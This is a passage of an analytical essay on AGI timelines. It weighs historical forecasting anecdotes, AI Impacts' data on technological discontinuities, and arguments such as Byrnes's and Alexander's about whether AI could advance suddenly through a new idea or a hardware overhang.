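Yudkowsky's essay says that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. The figure comes from a conversation early that year. Szilard had asked Isidor Rabi, Fermi's colleague at Columbia, to tell Fermi that work on chain reactions should stay secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and so made a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi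 said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

Many readers know this exchange from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, retells it. The story, which flatters Szilard, is his own recollection, not Rabi's or Fermi's. He recorded it on tape in about 1960, some twenty years after the exchange.

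Even if the account is accurate word for word, Fermi's answer of 10% was not a bad one, because nobody had yet looked for the neutrons. One success doesn't refute a 10% forecast, since about one in ten of a good forecaster's 10% possibilities should come true. Fermi also set up an experiment to find out, and had the result within weeks. Yudkowsky believes that Fermi said a year later that nuclear power, if possible at all, was fifty years off. That would be a much worse miss, but Yudkowsky admits that he didn't keep the citation, so it shouldn't count for much.

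### The Wright brothers

In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, tested a new glider on the coast of North Carolina. Their longest flight was 389 feet, but the wings produced too little lift. The brothers had taken the figures in their calculations from earlier experimenters. *Not within a Thousand Years*, a web page about the tests, explains that they could tell some figure was wrong but not which one, and that Wilbur was ready to quit.

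Octave Chanute, an engineer who had watched the tests, urged the brothers to continue and invited Wilbur to speak in Chicago that September. *The Wright Brothers* (Kelly, 1943), a biography that Orville authorised, describes what followed. Wilbur told the audience that the best published figures for air pressure on wings appeared to contain serious errors. Orville was alarmed that his brother might be wrong, so he made a small wind tunnel from an old box to check. The brothers then built a better one and tested over two hundred wing shapes in little more than two months. By Christmas they had the first tables from which anyone could design an aeroplane that would fly.

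The Wright brothers' 1902 glider was about twice as efficient as any earlier one. They made more than a thousand flights in it and worked out how to control it with a movable tail. After that they believed they could build a powered machine. In December 1902 they wrote to nearly a dozen companies asking for a light engine, found nothing suitable and built their own. They flew on 17 December 1903. So for about a year before the flight, the two people who knew most about flying expected to succeed.

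Almost everyone else was watching Samuel Langley, whose project had official support. On 7 October 1903, his aircraft fell into the Potomac River immediately after launch. Two days later, the *New York Times* published an article titled "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", which *If Anyone Builds It* quotes. The article suggested that evolving flight might take a thousand years for a bird with rudimentary wings and ten thousand for a bird with none. Mathematicians and mechanics might then produce a working machine in "from one million to ten million years", if they could also overcome the weakness of existing materials. That same day, Orville Wright noted in his diary that he and Wilbur had started assembling their aircraft.

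The newspaper was joking, at least about the number, and its editors had no special knowledge of flight. But the article illustrates Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed people. The Wrights had not been very secretive. They had given their tables to Chanute and others, and an engineering journal had printed Wilbur's Chicago speech, with its criticism of the published figures toned down. Chanute could have told the *New York Times* that two bicycle makers knew more about wings than Langley did, but the editors had no reason to ask him.

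### Fifty years or a thousand

Yudkowsky writes in his essay that Wilbur Wright told Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The website for Yudkowsky's later book gives the figure as a thousand years. Both figures have sources, but those sources date from after 1901.

The fifty-year version of Wilbur's remark dates back at least to a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal. Aviation Quotations quotes him as saying that he had told Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years", and that the shock of being wrong had made him give up prediction. The thousand-year version dates back at least to Kelly's book, published forty-two years after the event, in which Wilbur declares on the way home that man would not fly "within a thousand years". Orville had read and corrected the manuscript. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes a third version, in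 which Wilbur wrote that people would fly one day but not "within our lifetime", and suggests that Orville came to remember the remark as more extreme than it was.

Fifty years is the better figure. Wilbur gave it himself seven years after making the prediction, and it roughly agrees with "not within our lifetime", since he was 34 in 1901. But he was telling a self-deprecating story to an audience that had come to honour him, and he may have polished it. Whatever number he used in 1901, he was probably expressing disappointment after a bad summer rather than estimating how long the remaining work would take.

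### What two good stories can prove

The cases prove that people close to a breakthrough can fail to see it. One counterexample, such as Wilbur Wright in August 1901, is enough to refute the claim that a technology is always far off when nobody has a working design.

Fission and powered flight can't show how often experts wrongly call an invention distant, because people retell these cases for how they turned out. Suppose that over the past two centuries experts declared 1,000 inventions to be decades away. Whether 20 of them or 400 arrived within three years, an essayist could easily find two striking examples, so her readers couldn't tell whether the experts were wrong 2% of the time or 40%. Readers also rarely hear about the inventions that experts correctly called distant, because those cases surprise nobody. A fair sample would need a rule for choosing inventions that didn't depend on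 how they turned out.

The Bayes' rule calculation also needed an estimate of how often experts see no path when success is near. To estimate that, one would have to include the breakthroughs whose makers saw them coming. Even in these two cases, the answer depends on when one asks. Wilbur was in despair twenty-eight months before the first flight, but a year before it he was ordering an engine. Fermi said 10% in early 1939, but by the time he was building the pile he expected it to work. Yudkowsky allows for this, writing that Fermi could see how to do it by the last three months. The two cases are therefore some evidence that leading researchers can fail to see a path two or three years before success but do see one a year before, while outsiders may not see one until the end.

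### Fusion, always decades away

Controlled fusion is the best-known case of a technology taking longer than an expert predicted. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as the sun does. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to control this release "within the next two decades". He had some reason for optimism, since fission had gone from discovery to a working reactor in four years. The first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1952, had also shown that people could produce fusion if they didn't need to control it.

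In January 1958, British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA was producing neutrons, a possible sign of fusion. John Cockcroft said he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from the kind of fusion they were trying to achieve. He was wrong, and his colleagues withdrew the claim within months. Fermi is said to have put the odds against a chain reaction at 90%, but Cockcroft's mistake shows that experts can also be too optimistic about a breakthrough.

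American planners were more careful in 1976. Their schedules put a demonstration fusion reactor in 1990 with the largest budget and in 2005 with a moderate one. If spending stayed at about its existing level, they expected no reactor at all. In 1980 Congress passed a law aiming for a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, but did not provide the money. In 1997 the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Its much larger international successor, ITER, was at first due to start up in 2016. The organisation building it moved the date to 2025, and in 2024 it put the start of research at 2034.

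In December 2022 a laboratory in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet by firing 2.05 megajoules of laser light at it, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. More than seventy years after Bhabha's speech, no fusion plant supplies power to a grid.

Experts can also be too hopeful, as AI's founders were. Somebody who said in 1955 or 1970 that fusion power was more than fifty years away would have been right. But fusion is an anecdote too, and sceptics pick it for its outcome, just as Yudkowsky picked his. It also isn't a clear example of failed forecasting, because the planners of 1976 said that a reactor would not come without more money, which they didn't get. A shortage of money is unlikely to be what delays AGI in 2026.

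### Knowing how far there is to go

A nuclear chain reaction has a measurable threshold. *Nuclear fission* (2026) gives the first requirement, that each fission must release more than one neutron on average. Some neutrons escape or get absorbed, so whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. If *k* is 0.99, a million fissions in one generation lead to only about 43 in the thousandth generation after it, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. If *k* is 1.01, they lead to about 21 billion. A small improvement to a pile just below the threshold can therefore produce a runaway reaction.

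Physicists could measure how strongly neutrons multiplied in a pile too small to sustain a reaction, and they had a theory of how the result would change with more uranium or purer graphite. In 1942 Fermi took measurements as his team added layers to the pile, and used them to calculate in advance which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. In early 1939 he could only guess, because he had the theory but nobody had done the measurement.

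The Wrights had something similar once they had their wind-tunnel tables. They calculated that a machine weighing 600 pounds would need about eight horsepower. Their engine produced about twelve, so they knew they could add another 150 pounds to strengthen the wings and other parts.

A technology that has a threshold can still take a long time to reach it. Szilard understood in 1933 what a chain reaction needed, but for five years he didn't know whether any element would work. Fusion also has a threshold. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and for how long, to produce more energy than it loses. For decades afterwards, physicists could measure how far short of those conditions they were, but the hot gas kept leaking out of their machines in ways they had not predicted. In 1939 Szilard drafted a letter, which Einstein signed, to warn President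 Roosevelt about atomic weapons. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that even Szilard could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

Published definitions of AGI set different thresholds, and nobody has a scale that shows how far a system is from any of them. Even GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in one set-up of ARC-AGI-3 did not settle whether it was AGI. Researchers also have no theory of what it would take to cross any of these thresholds. Their scaling laws are fitted formulas that link a model's average prediction error to its size, data and computing power, but no formula predicts from that error whether a model can do most human intellectual work.

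The closest equivalent to *k* in AI might be the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to once AI systems do the research. A fast takeoff would require this number to be high enough, but a system could meet the definition of AGI even if it were low. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure it.

People who think AGI is near can't calculate which step will be enough, as Fermi did in 1942. People who think it is far off can't yet support their view with a measurement either, whereas a fusion physicist in 1960 could support her claim that power stations were a long way off by measuring her machine against Lawson's threshold.

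## How often technologies have made sudden jumps

To learn how often technologies advance suddenly, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collected records for 38 measures of technological progress, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of a message across the Atlantic. The group worked out how far new records were ahead of the earlier trend and published the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). The results bear on whether AGI might arrive suddenly, but not on whether it will arrive soon.

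### How to measure a jump

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts subtracts the five years that have passed and records a discontinuity of 95 years.

The George Washington Bridge in New York is an example of a sudden jump. As Korzekwa (2020) explains in *Description vs simulated prediction*, the record span for a suspension bridge grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. Two years later, in 1931, the new bridge beat that record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

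AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years. It called a discontinuity "large" if it was at least a hundred years, so the invented machine above falls just short of that threshold. It called one "robust" if the old trend was clear enough for the new record to fall plainly outside it. When records are few and scattered, some will land far from any line drawn through them, so even a jump of a hundred years may mean little. Katja Grace, one of the researchers, judged which jumps were robust case by case, without a formula.

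Identifying a jump also requires deciding what the old trend was. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers assumed either a straight line or steady percentage growth, whichever seemed to fit, and took the average rate between an earlier record and the latest one. They did not test records with fewer than two before them, because there was no trend to break. After two jumps in a row, they generally accepted that a new, faster trend had begun.

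### What the researchers found

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, 15 had at least one of more than a hundred, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. The researchers found 88 discontinuities in all, but only 14 were large and robust, and just ten events produced those 14. (One event can break several trends at once.)

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
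|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German weapon, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
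| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

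The atomic bomb was the largest of these jumps. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable was a huge advance, even though it worked very badly. Until then, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The cable could carry a short message in hours, but a 98-word message took 16 hours, and the cable failed permanently within weeks. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts based its figure of 2,085 years on a message of 140 characters.

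Many famous inventions caused no jump that AI Impacts could find. Penicillin did not break the trend in American deaths from syphilis, which were falling fastest slightly before the drug could have been widely used. The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of telecommunications links rose smoothly for decades.

Two of the smooth cases come from AI. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that it mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other entrant mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts still put it less than ten years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on only two earlier contests, so this is weak evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary step. Chess programs have a much longer record. From 1984 to 2018, the best program's rating never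 jumped ten years ahead of the trend, and progress was so smooth that a 2008 rating only four years ahead stands out. The sample includes no trend for language models.

### From the count to a base rate

On average, each trend had about one large and robust jump per thousand years, which implies about a 1% chance per decade for any single measure. But people measure AI in many ways, and a jump in any of several could matter. If a hundred unrelated measures each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a jump in a given year, the chance of at least one jump that year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10%. Measures of AI tend to rise together, so the true figure would be lower, though still well above 0.1%.

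AI Impacts also found that large, robust jumps supplied an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. This figure suits the question about AGI better than the yearly rate does, because it doesn't depend on when AGI comes. If AGI corresponds to some unknown level on a scale, there is about a 14% chance that AI will pass that level during a large jump. Grace, who reads the 14% in the same way, wrote that jumps had turned out to be more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

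She also noticed that a jump often marks the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, someone who plans to start preparing after a jump in AI can't count on progress returning to its old pace.

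### The problem of looking for jumps

All these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It wanted to know how easily it could find large ones and where they tend to happen. It gathered about ninety suggestions from friends, readers, questions on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty and image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. It then favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which it could find data. AI Impacts describes its rate as a "loose upper bound" on the rate in similar trends. But it may have missed some jumps, since it examined certain trends only over short periods.

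In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia page on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the technologies. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for a large and robust jump, which left 4 out of 50, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' own figure of 32%.

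In a comment on Sempere's post, one of the AI Impacts researchers explained most of this gap. AI Impacts had calculated its 32% from cases that somebody had suggested and that had then looked promising on a first check, whereas Sempere had started from something much closer to all technologies. The two studies shared eight cases. Sempere had provisionally called seven of them big, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of those seven, all large and robust. That is 43%, so his guess of a third was reasonable, though seven cases are too few to settle it.

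The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a jump. Sempere counted printing as a big one and was surprised that AI Impacts had not. The real price of books fell sharply after the printing press appeared, but it had fallen by a similar amount not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment, so Grace could not identify a clear trend that the press broke. Sempere replied, fairly, that requiring robustness excludes real jumps for which the data are poor. But he relied on quick reading, and he admits that someone with his interest in discontinuities may see too many of them.

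His categories are also broad. "Aviation" covers dozens of possible measures, and a jump in any one of them is enough for aviation to count, so the rate for a single measure should be lower than 8%.

Both studies estimate about 0.001 jumps a year, but Sempere reached that figure in two ways, the first of which is poor. He found that technologies took an average of 1,055 years to go from first mention to first big jump, which implies about a 0.1% chance a year. But that average is inflated by cases like flying machines, which people had been writing about for a very long time. When he left out printing and counted only the years from 1750 onward, the average fell to 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance a year for a technology that jumps at all. If one technology in ten does, the overall chance is again about 0.1% a year. For AI, he raised the estimate to a 30% chance of ever having a large and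 robust jump, and 2% a year if it does. He said he had not done this in a principled way.

We can use Sempere's result to roughly correct the 14%. If technologies picked without regard to jumps have about a quarter as many jumps as AI Impacts' cases (8% against 32%), the chance of AI reaching a given level during a large jump drops to 3 or 4%. That is a starting estimate, before considering anything specific to AI.

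### What one chooses to measure

The atomic bomb's gain in energy per unit of weight equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and other ways of estimating that rate still give more than 3,000 years. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear gain in energy per dollar. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to build per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT excludes the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb.

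AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests why measures might differ in this way. People search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find many small ones, so progress there is gradual. Other results in the dataset fit this idea, since trends in incidental features of products, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. A sceptic about sudden AGI could reasonably argue that the economic value of AI should therefore rise smoothly, because companies care about it a great deal.

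But the bomb is an awkward example for this sceptic. Its weight mattered because it let a single aircraft destroy a city. Someone in 1944 who had followed only the cost of explosives would not have foreseen that, even though their trend was accurate.

The shape of the earlier trend can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, and AI Impacts puts it 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing in a straight line or by a steady percentage. But AI Impacts drew the trend from the British navy's largest ships, which had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and the jumps among the navy's own ships disappear. The curve reaches infinity in the late 1860s, however, so its predictions of ship size would soon have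 been badly wrong.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them look small in a fast-moving field. In 2020 a commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American project that had spent $1 trillion on AI, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. He calculated that this ten-thousandfold increase would put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, because the computing power used by leading AI systems was growing so quickly. AI Impacts would not have counted it even as a moderate discontinuity. The absence of ten-year jumps in a fast-moving part of AI is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

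Another commenter thought the exercise was nearly useless. He argued that researchers who look hard enough can find some measure on which almost any advance looks gradual, and that it would be better to ask whether the advance was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships improved over centuries, for example, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs.

### Whether AGI would be a first appearance

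AI Impacts left out every case in which a measure rises from zero. For example, when a company sells the first scooter of a new brand, the number of those scooters rises from zero to one. Counting such cases would make every invention an infinite jump. But AGI might also be a rise from zero, in which case the base rate might not apply to it.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written when the group had confirmed only about five jumps, considers the possibility that AGI, as a new kind of thing, might have important abilities on which no earlier machine scores anything, and that its first scores might be high. New inventions do sometimes start high in some respect. The first aeroplane was about forty feet wide, and no series of narrower aeroplanes came before it. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability will also move some broader measure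 that people already follow. For example, an AGI that transformed the economy would change how much profit a company could make from given resources, and that measure has a long history.

Flight mostly supports the reply. Sempere counts the Wright brothers as a big discontinuity, but AI Impacts' list of airspeed records begins in 1903, the year of their first flight, so it has no earlier trend for them to break. The list's only jump, in 1956, was worth 19 years of progress. The first aeroplane was also unremarkable compared with other transport. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly that of the fastest ocean liners, and it flew a few hundred feet. The large jump came in 1919, when an aeroplane could finally fly the 1,600 miles or so across the Atlantic and made the crossing about four times as fast as a liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years by then, but this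 had not affected the record for crossing the ocean because they could not fly far enough.

The atomic bomb also gives AI Impacts good reason to think that its method would catch an important first appearance. Nuclear explosions went from none to one in 1945, and a broader measure, explosive energy per unit of weight, jumped by the equivalent of 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. The example is less reassuring, though, because the jump was so large, and whether first appearances are likely to be small is a separate question from whether the method would catch them.

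If AGI means a system that can do the great majority of human intellectual work, then present systems already score something on the same scale, and AGI would be a further point on an existing trend. In that case the base rate of sudden jumps is relevant, although nobody has a good long record of the trend. If general intelligence is instead all or nothing, and today's systems have none of it, then AGI would be the first appearance of a new ability. The base rate would then be weak evidence about AGI itself, but it would still be relevant to the broader measures that AGI would affect.

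### Before and after a major advance

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) looked at what tends to happen around important inventions, whether or not they caused a measurable jump. He left out giant ships and buildings, which mostly needed somebody with the money and desire to build them. He found that the first version of an invention is nearly always bad. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first non-stop flight across it ended in a crash landing. The atomic bomb was the clearest exception. Its makers were working in wartime with extremely scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

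Rapid improvement usually follows a sudden jump. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but after the invention of the laser in 1960 it doubled every six months for more than fifteen years. Computer hardware is a counterexample, since it kept improving at a steady rate through several changes of technology. Korzekwa also found that lesser-known advances often come shortly before a famous one, which is one reason many supposed jumps turned out to be smaller when AI Impacts measured them. He admits that this pattern may only reflect that technology in general sped up after 1700.

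Korzekwa's last pattern is that experts often disagreed about which methods would work until somebody succeeded. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to be any good, and some scientists on the atomic bomb project thought the weapon might not go off at all. If this is typical, disagreement among AI researchers about how to reach AGI is weak evidence that success is far off. However, Korzekwa studied only projects that succeeded, and most of his cases came from AI Impacts' list of likely jumps. He put the chance at about 50% that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong.

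He also distinguishes between being uncertain and being confused. The researchers he studied disagreed about important facts, but they broadly agreed on what the problem was and mostly knew what they didn't know. The argument between Greg Brockman and Yann LeCun over whether language models can reach AGI looks rather like the arguments over laser designs, but the argument over what would count as AGI is different, because the people trying to build a laser all knew what it was supposed to do.

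## Ways in which AI could advance suddenly

How often past technologies advanced in sudden jumps is a good guide to AI only if AI resembles those technologies, and people who expect a sudden advance usually have some reason to think it doesn't. Grace (2018) began collecting their reasons in *Will AI see sudden progress?* because years of debate had changed few minds. None of the reasons quite convinced her, but she knew that many people who had thought about the question disagreed, and she suspected that she was missing something.

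Much of the attention has gone to three possibilities. AI may lack only one important idea, enormous computing power may already be available when researchers find a new idea, and AI systems may speed up the research that produces their successors.

### A missing idea

If a technology is simple, people may find it in a few steps, or even one. If it is also very valuable, each step should be a large advance. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument when people apply it to intelligence, and gives some reasons why intelligence might be simple. Evolution seems to have produced human intelligence fairly quickly. Some people also suspect that a large class of intellectual work mostly requires the kinds of thinking a Go player uses.

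The argument implies a jump only if researchers haven't found the algorithm yet. If today's methods already contain it, as Greg Brockman's optimism suggests, the remaining work is mostly adding computing power, which people can do gradually.

AI Impacts finds the argument weak. People have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare, so simplicity alone can't make a jump likely. The group would change its mind if it saw a strong reason to think intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

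Yudkowsky thinks the history of apes gives a strong reason to expect that AI could advance suddenly. Our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, and people with brains of the same design later built nuclear power stations. Chimpanzees' brains have most of the same parts, but chimpanzees have built nothing comparable. He infers that a small change to the design of a mind can add many abilities at once.

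The usual reply is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not engineering. AI Impacts doubts that early humans were so much better than other apes at surviving and reproducing. If evolution had selected for engineering, it might have produced mediocre engineers with chimpanzee-sized brains long before it produced good ones. Humans may also owe their success more to language, which lets them share and accumulate discoveries, than to cleverer individual brains.

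A reply to *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepts that there must have been simple changes that made apes much better at building up a culture, since humans evolved. But AI researchers are less likely to overlook changes like that, because AI companies pay people to look for them, whereas evolution was not directed at finding them. The comparison with apes is therefore good evidence that small changes to a mind can have huge effects, but much weaker evidence that researchers will find many of those effects in one step.

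### Byrnes and the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for what it can teach people about making AI safe, agrees with Yann LeCun that language models will never become AGI. He finds no comfort in this. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack, and that AI will advance with frightening speed once somebody finds it. ("Foom" is slang for an AI shooting from unimpressive to far beyond human ability.)

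Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It contains about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one general-purpose learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, which is fairly small. Yet people have invented farming, science and rockets using this one design, unmodified. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but the theories contradict each other and nobody has turned one into a program that does anything impressive. So there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has worked out.

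Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. That would take about a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using to train language models in 2022. He also guesses that once the new method can do anything that looks like a step towards AGI, researchers will need at most about 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, which he defines roughly as figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects this to take two years at most, and thinks a single training run might be enough to get from one to the other. AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, allows millions of person-years for the same gap.

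The figure of 30 person-years depends on a difference in how language models and brain-like systems learn. A language model begins by imitating human writing, so it becomes useful early, but it then runs short of examples to imitate. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to have no such shortcut. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says it takes a great deal of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far past that level. A brain-like system would therefore seem useless for most of its development.

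Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* disputed this step. One pointed out that modern language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but researchers still took many years to get from there to today's models. The same commenter thought researchers could combine almost any new method with imitation or with existing language models, which would make progress more gradual. Another, who had worked on computer models of a different part of the brain, suspected that AGI would be "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM".

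Byrnes challenges people who expect gradual progress to name an obstacle that would let a new kind of AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. Some such obstacle has held language models back for years, which Byrnes attributes to their dependence on imitation. His case for a sudden advance therefore depends on there being a missing idea, and on that idea leading to systems that gain little from imitating people and can't usefully build on companies' existing language models.

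He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier. His examples are wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Only the chain reaction is a deep discovery about nature, and the first reactor came nearly four years after physicists detected the extra neutrons.

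His theory is also hard to test in advance. If he is right, the crucial research will look like obscure experiments with toy programs until it is nearly finished, so the absence of visible progress fits his view as well as LeCun's. But he does make one testable prediction, that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, however much their makers improve them.

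### How long a missing idea might take

Byrnes guesses, without much confidence, that AGI is 5 to 25 years away. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, gets a nearer date from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *n* years has a 50% chance of lasting *n* more. In the usual mathematical version, the chance of lasting at least another *t* years is *n* ÷ (*n* + *t*), which is 75% when *t* is a third of *n*.

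The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. Nine years have passed without another idea as important, so the rule gives a 25% chance of one within the next three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning, the broader method of training large neural networks, to about 2010. The same calculation gives a 25% chance of something that important within about five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm can't safely assume AGI is far off.

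This usefully corrects the claim that a new paradigm must take decades, but it is a weaker argument for expecting one soon, because the rule is meant for people who know almost nothing else. On Alexander's list of landmarks, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967, from modern deep learning. Applied in 1970, the rule would have given an even chance of the next landmark arriving by 1973. Even if an idea as important as the transformer arrives as soon as the rule predicts, it might not be the one that AGI needs.

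Alexander replies that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, so the next idea should come sooner than the rule predicts. This growth is a fair reason to expect more discoveries, though Byrnes would add that many people have tried and failed to solve famous mathematical problems.

### Computers waiting for a better method

A new idea would have more effect if its discoverers could use it on a large scale immediately. They could do this if there were a hardware overhang, meaning computing power already in place that a new method could use.

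Suppose the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and somebody finds a method that can match the best existing models with 10²⁴. A company that already has the computers for the largest runs could then use the new method with 500 times the computation needed to match those models, without buying more chips. If the largest runs had been growing fourfold each year, a 500-fold increase would normally have taken about four and a half years.

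Whether an overhang of 500 times matters depends on how much a system gains from more computing power. One of Byrnes's critics estimated that an AI as able as a skilled human would need 30 to 300 times as much computing power to become far better than the best human, provided its makers adapted it well to each size. An overhang of 500 times would cover this. But in practice the critic expected smaller returns, with each tenfold increase adding about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability once AI matched top humans. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and only about one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average.) Going from skilled human to far better than the best human is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, which at that rate would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

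A new AI method could lead to a successful product faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer's invention and ChatGPT, the first very successful product based on it, and some people find that gap reassuring. Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up. They have now scaled up, so a method discovered in 2030 wouldn't have to wait for that.

AI Impacts objects that an overhang can make a jump larger but can't start one. If extra computing power were a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using it, and none would be left for a sudden improvement. A large overhang can appear only when something else changes suddenly, such as when someone discovers a much better method. The group makes the same objection to the worry that a company could copy its first AGI a million times. Anybody can copy a new audio player onto millions of computers,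 but this causes no great leap because those computers already have a slightly worse one.

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs for a given level of performance had been halving about every 8 months, though the figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. A 500-fold saving is about nine halvings, which equals six years of ordinary progress at the central rate. That would fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. At the slowest rate, the saving would equal a little over ten years of progress and so would just meet the threshold.

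However, a single yearly rate of efficiency improvement may be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the past gain appeared only at large scale. When they tested well-known improvements on small models, these saved surprisingly little compute. Much of the total gain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over earlier designs grows with model size.

These findings are evidence against a small group making the decisive advance on a few cheap machines, because the method might not look special at that scale. They are less reassuring about large companies, because if a method's advantage grows with scale, small tests will understate what it can do, and a company with 500 times the computing power might be surprised by the result. A careful company could avoid most of the surprise by testing the method at several sizes in between. Byrnes thinks these findings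 don't apply to his scenario, because he attributes the long series of efficiency gains to language models' particular need for data and computing power.

Alexander doesn't think the overhang has to cause a jump. He argues that leading companies won't risk much on a different approach while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few confusing months trying proposals that others have already published, after which progress will continue from roughly where it stopped. He and Byrnes both think a new method could use existing computers straight away, but Alexander expects it to keep the old trend going, while Byrnes expects it to make that trend irrelevant.

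### AI that improves AI

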